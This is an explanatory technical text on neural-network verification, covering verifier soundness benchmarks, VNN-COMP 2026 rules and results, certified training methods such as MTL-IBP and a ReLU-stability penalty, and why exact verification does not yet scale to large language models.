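Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They picked a random point near the edge of each ball and trained the network to misclassify it. They also trained the network on attacks so that it would resist everything else in the ball. They then ran much stronger attacks, one of them with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and discarded every counterexample these found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely,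 the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly. The benchmark mixes problems that have hidden counterexamples with ordinary ones, so that developers cannot assume every "robust" verdict is wrong.

Four verifiers took the test, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

| Verifier | False "robust" verdicts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
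| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support vision transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the 206 problems. The training aimed to make the wrong class lead by 0.01, far more than rounding errors in such small networks are likely to explain.

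α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with the software library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. When this was false, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence for each other if they share code. The library's developers have fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi.

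Passing the test does not prove that a verifier is sound, because the benchmark covers only nine network designs with at most 75 inputs. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, uses a test that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every activation lies within the bounds it has computed. A single activation outside them reveals an error, even if the final verdict is right.

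### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Counterexamples near the border raise a smaller problem. Before 2026, the competition accepted a counterexample that violated the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the question, so that two contradictory answers can both count as correct. For example, the original two-neuron classifier has a robust radius of 1.25, so it is robust on the ball with ε = 1.24999. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1.25005, 0) would pass as a counterexample, because its margin is −0.0001.

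Since 2026, the input must lie in the ball exactly, which rules this point out. The organisers run the network on the input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained networks, and check whether the scores violate the property exactly. If they do, the counterexample is correct and any verifier that reported "robust" was wrong.

A counterexample whose scores only come within 10⁻⁴ of a violation goes into a separate class. It earns full points but cannot be used against another verifier. In the example, the point (1.24999, 0) lies in the ball and has a margin of 0.00002, so it would fall into this class. A verifier that returned it would get full points, and so would one that correctly proved the network robust.

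Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds its calculations, so a different version or processor could still change a borderline input's class. Fixing the version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but doesn't establish whether such an input is a counterexample for every implementation of the network.

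## 2019 to 2026: training for verifiability and the results of competitions

A network's training can affect verification time more than its size does. Tests of MIPVerify showed that two networks with the same architecture can take very different times to verify, largely because one has far more unstable ReLUs than the other.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep neurons stable. With the largest-change norm, the range of a first-layer neuron's ẑ has a width of 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For 784 weights with an average size of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the width is 7.84, so the range is likely to include zero. If training sets nine tenths of these weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the width falls to about 0.78 and the neuron is much more likely to be stable. Narrower ranges in one layer also narrow the ranges in the next.

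Two networks can even compute the same function and still differ in difficulty. Suppose a neuron is always active and its ẑ lies between 0 and 4. Since

```
ẑ  =  2 + max(ẑ − 2, 0) − max(2 − ẑ, 0)
```

two unstable neurons can replace this stable one without changing any output. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, ReluSplitter, that makes verification problems harder on purpose by destabilising neurons while preserving the network's function.

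### A penalty on unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made fast verification a goal of training. For every neuron, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

```
penalty  =  −tanh(1 + u·l)
```

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a stable neuron, l and u have the same sign or one of them is zero, so u·l is at least 0 and the penalty lies between −1 and −0.76. For an unstable neuron with l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is 0.995. A simpler penalty could use only the signs of l and u, but its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it.

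When l is negative and u is positive, gradient descent on this penalty lowers u and raises l, which narrows the range. It also shifts the neuron's bias towards the phase that already covers more of the range, so a neuron with limits −1 and 3 tends to become always active. The penalty is most sensitive to u·l where u·l = −1. At limits of −2 and 2 it is only about a hundredth as sensitive, so it acts mainly on neurons that are already fairly close to stable.

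Xiao and colleagues need the bounds l and u at every training step, so they compute them with interval arithmetic. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, the plain version overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5 per cent, and an improved version by less than 36.8 per cent. Both versions identify every neuron that is actually unstable, so the penalty applies to all of them.

They verified the networks with MIPVerify and first tried simpler measures. The table shows an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where each row adds one step to the row above:

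| Training | Standard accuracy | Proved robust | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Some ReLUs pruned | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows have a limit of two minutes. With the penalty on unstable neurons, the verifier proved 94.33 per cent of images robust in an average of 0.49 seconds, 13 times as fast as in the last row. Across the experiments, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times as fast. Most of the total improvement came earlier, from removing weights.

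The three simpler measures reduced standard accuracy by 0.23 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues say that accuracy on MNIST remained state of the art after they added the penalty. The rise from 91.58 to 94.33 per cent may include proofs for images on which the verifier had previously run out of time, so it does not show that the network became more robust.

The method did less well on CIFAR-10. It gave proofs of robustness for 45.93 per cent of images at ε = 2/255 and 20.27 per cent at 8/255, while MIPVerify had already proved at least 49.80 and 22.40 per cent robust on networks with certified training. A stable neuron is linear over the whole perturbation ball, so a network with few unstable neurons is nearly linear near its training images. This restriction probably matters more for photographs than for digits.

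### Training on a bound

Certified training puts a verifier's bound directly into the loss. For a classifier with margins m₁, m₂ and so on, the usual loss is

```
loss  =  ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)
```

The loss falls whenever a margin rises. If a bounding method gives a valid lower bound on every margin over the ball, putting these bounds into the loss formula gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Gradient descent can then lower that upper bound.

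For the two-neuron classifier of the first section with ε = 1, there is only one margin:

| Margin in the formula | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| At the worst point | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Lower bound from interval arithmetic | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Ordinary training uses the loss in the first row. Training on attacks is meant to use the second, but may give a lower loss. For example, an attack that gets stuck in the left-hand triangle of the square gives a loss of 0.08. Certified training with interval arithmetic uses the third row.

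In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues showed that training a network to minimise a loss computed from interval bounds can make it provably robust, even though these are the loosest of the common bounds. Looseness matters less in training than in verification, because training can change the weights until the bounds become tighter. Interval bounds are also quick enough to compute at every training step.

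But training against a loose bound restricts the network more than robustness requires. Suppose the margin of the small classifier is 2.5 − w(z₁ + z₂), and training chooses w. At ε = 1 the true worst-case margin is 2.5 − 2w, which is positive for w below 1.25. The interval bound is 2.5 − 4w, which is positive only for w below 0.625. Interval training therefore pushes the weight on these neurons below half of what robustness allows, which is one reason certified networks lose standard accuracy.

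A network trained for one bound may also be easy to verify only with that bound. Xiao and colleagues cite a comparison by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, in which their method and Wong and Kolter's each gave much weaker certificates on networks trained with the other.

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, uses a weighted average of two losses:

```
loss  =  (1 − λ)·(loss at the point an attack finds)  +  λ·(loss from interval arithmetic)
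```

The attack's loss is never above the true worst-case loss and the interval loss is never below it, so some λ between 0 and 1 makes their weighted average equal to the true worst-case loss. In the example, with an attack that got stuck at 0.08, that λ is about 0.24. Nobody knows this value for a real network, so the designer tries several. A small λ restricts the weights less than pure interval training does, which usually allows better standard accuracy.

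The average is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier has to check the finished network, and the bounds from interval arithmetic alone are often too loose for this. Many certificates for networks trained this way therefore depend on branch and bound.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six networks for a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value the robust accuracy could have:

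| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
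| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing time. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified networks. The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 support this conclusion, because the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may well be the more robust of the two, and the verifier cannot determine whether it is. At 8/255 a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than 1.4 points, so larger gains there have to come from training.

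These results are much better than those of 2019, when MIPVerify's best CIFAR-10 networks had standard accuracies of about 61 per cent at 2/255 and 27 per cent at 8/255. Certified networks are still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right. At 8/255 the certified network misclassifies about 43 per cent of unaltered images and provides a guarantee on about 35 per cent. Few people would accept that trade-off in a product, though the one at 2/255 is debatable.

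Some of this loss comes from making the network robust, since training on attacks also tends to lower standard accuracy. The rest comes from requiring that a verifier can prove the robustness, but the table does not show how large each part is.

### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Verifiers are tested on instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with 100 images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses between equally priced servers, with either more processors or a graphics card.

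A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". An uncertain answer therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed, so speed matters only for finishing within the time limit.

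The penalty can change a tool's ranking. In 2026 NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 penalised answers left it with a negative total and no points for the benchmark. Without those answers it would have earned 89 points, just enough to overtake PyRAT for third place.

Participants also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the participants form the regular track, and others with at least one vote form an extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

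### The leading verifiers from 2020 to 2026

The competition's first edition, in 2020, had no overall ranking. Since 2021 it has used common file formats for networks and properties, and α,β-CROWN has come first every year. The tools ranked behind it have varied. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports that BaDNB, which combines Lagrangian decomposition with filtered smart branching, came third in 2021. MN-BaB, which adds joint constraints on groups of neurons, was among the top five in 2022. In 2025 NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

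Over these years most of the field moved to graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues list four of the seven ranked tools of 2025 as running on machines with a graphics processor. In 2026 ten of thirteen did, including all of the top eight. Scores from different years are not comparable because the benchmarks and rules change. The organisers are considering fixed benchmarks to measure progress from year to year.

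In 2017 Reluplex needed days to check some properties of the aircraft networks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances for the same networks, with a limit of less than two minutes per instance.

These are the results of the 2026 regular track for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score, of 2,400 | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
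|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the instances and lost most of its missing points on a benchmark of vision transformers. It proved 123 of the 200 instances there, while ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200. Under the rules ACT's answers stand, because no tool produced a counterexample. They may be correct, but the same benchmark had already hidden Marabou's false proofs in 2023, so they deserve an independent check.

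### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people create largely by telling an AI model what they want. Vibecheck came within 3 per cent of the winner's score and received no penalties.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN and other ways of enclosing a network's outputs. Wehbe and Bak describe only its branch and bound on graphics processors as "maybe new". Bak had written an earlier verifier, nnenum, and helps to organise the competition, so the AI tool had an expert to direct it. The result shows that an expert with an AI tool can now turn years of published methods into a competitive verifier within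 months, but it is weaker evidence that an AI tool could have invented those methods.

A clean record on 3,373 instances is encouraging, but it does not establish that the program is sound, since false proofs can go unnoticed.

### What a simple verifier can do

Kaulen entered SuperSimple to see how many instances need an advanced verifier. SuperSimple first runs an attack by projected gradient descent, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. If neither bound is good enough, it stops without branching.

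This was enough for 46 per cent of the instances. SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Most of the counterexamples in the competition are therefore easy to find, and branching helps mainly with proofs. On Kaulen's own benchmark of certified networks, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but no proofs. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 instances and left 22 undecided.

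The benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark can no longer separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. More than half of the instances SuperSimple solved came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that makes up almost a third of the track's instances. Rescaling keeps safeNLP from dominating the scores, but safeNLP still dominates the count of solved instances.

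### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Sorting some of the benchmarks by size does not sort them by difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
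| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks and image generators have so few inputs that a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014, and its instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. When only one pixel can change, the input region is a short line, and most neurons may be stable along it, however many the network has.

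The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but every pixel can change, and splitting a neuron does not linearise their other operations, such as softmax and products of activations. On the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to −1 or 1, the tools solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and proved none robust.

The choice of instances also affects these figures. The α,β-CROWN team removed vision-transformer and CIFAR-100 instances that plain bound propagation could already prove. A random selection of images would have given higher rates, so the last column does not estimate how often a verifier succeeds on such networks in general.

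### How well the methods scale

Exact verification has progressed from networks with 300 ReLUs in 2017 to VGG-16, but several features of the evidence weaken the case that it now scales to large networks.

One is tuning. A verifier can have dozens of settings, and participants see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would, on 79 networks from the literature with 100 images each. For the three verifiers that used graphics processors, the numbers solved within an hour at ε = 0.012 were:

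| Verifier | MNIST, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

BaDNB's large lead on CIFAR-10 is unexpected given the competition rankings. However, the comparison used older versions of the tools. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one tool solved, König counts 2,262 as counterexamples, so the CIFAR-10 results mostly measure how well each tool finds counterexamples with its default settings. In the competition's defence, teams have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, so the settings must at least work on new instances of the same kind.

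König's results also show that the verifiers complement one another. Only 1,048 of the CIFAR-10 instances were solved by all three. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most, but every instance it solved was also solved by at least one of the other two. Among the verifiers that run on ordinary processors, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 instances and VeriNet 841, while running both for half the time each solved 963. It therefore makes sense to try several verifiers on a hard problem, and the winner's score alone understates what the verifiers can solve together.

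Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track. α,β-CROWN earned full marks on the other 17 and scored slightly lower than Vibecheck on the seven, so its team's proposals did not decide first place. But they may have widened its lead over other tools. α,β-CROWN beat PyRAT by an average of 38 points on the seven and 16 on the rest. Teams naturally propose the kind of problems they work on, so this difference does not imply unfairness.

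Many of the certified changes are also very small. The vision-transformer instances allow each pixel to change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A benchmark for indoor robots allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller movements than a real robot's camera makes.

This objection applies less to properties with few inputs. The aircraft properties cover whole ranges of flight situations, and the cersyve benchmark covers the entire permitted range of states of small control systems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 cersyve instances. Exact verification is already useful for such controllers, even though its results on images cover only tiny changes.

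Large language models are much further from being verified. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. Parameter counts are misleading, but the other measures are no more encouraging. Language models use the operations that make the small transformers hard to verify, and repeat them in many more layers. Their inputs are words, for which a ball of small numerical changes has no obvious meaning, and a property such as "gives no dangerous advice" is not a linear condition on a few scores.

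SafeNLP avoids these difficulties by verifying only a small part of a language system. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies that list, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks this second network over a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or the language model itself. The benchmark's designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

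Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in order to handle larger networks. NNV, which came fifth in 2026, can estimate the range of outputs from samples when its exact methods cannot handle a network. The result then holds only with a stated probability. The NeuralSAT team has also begun to develop ways of bounding GPT-style models, which it described in a September 2026 paper.
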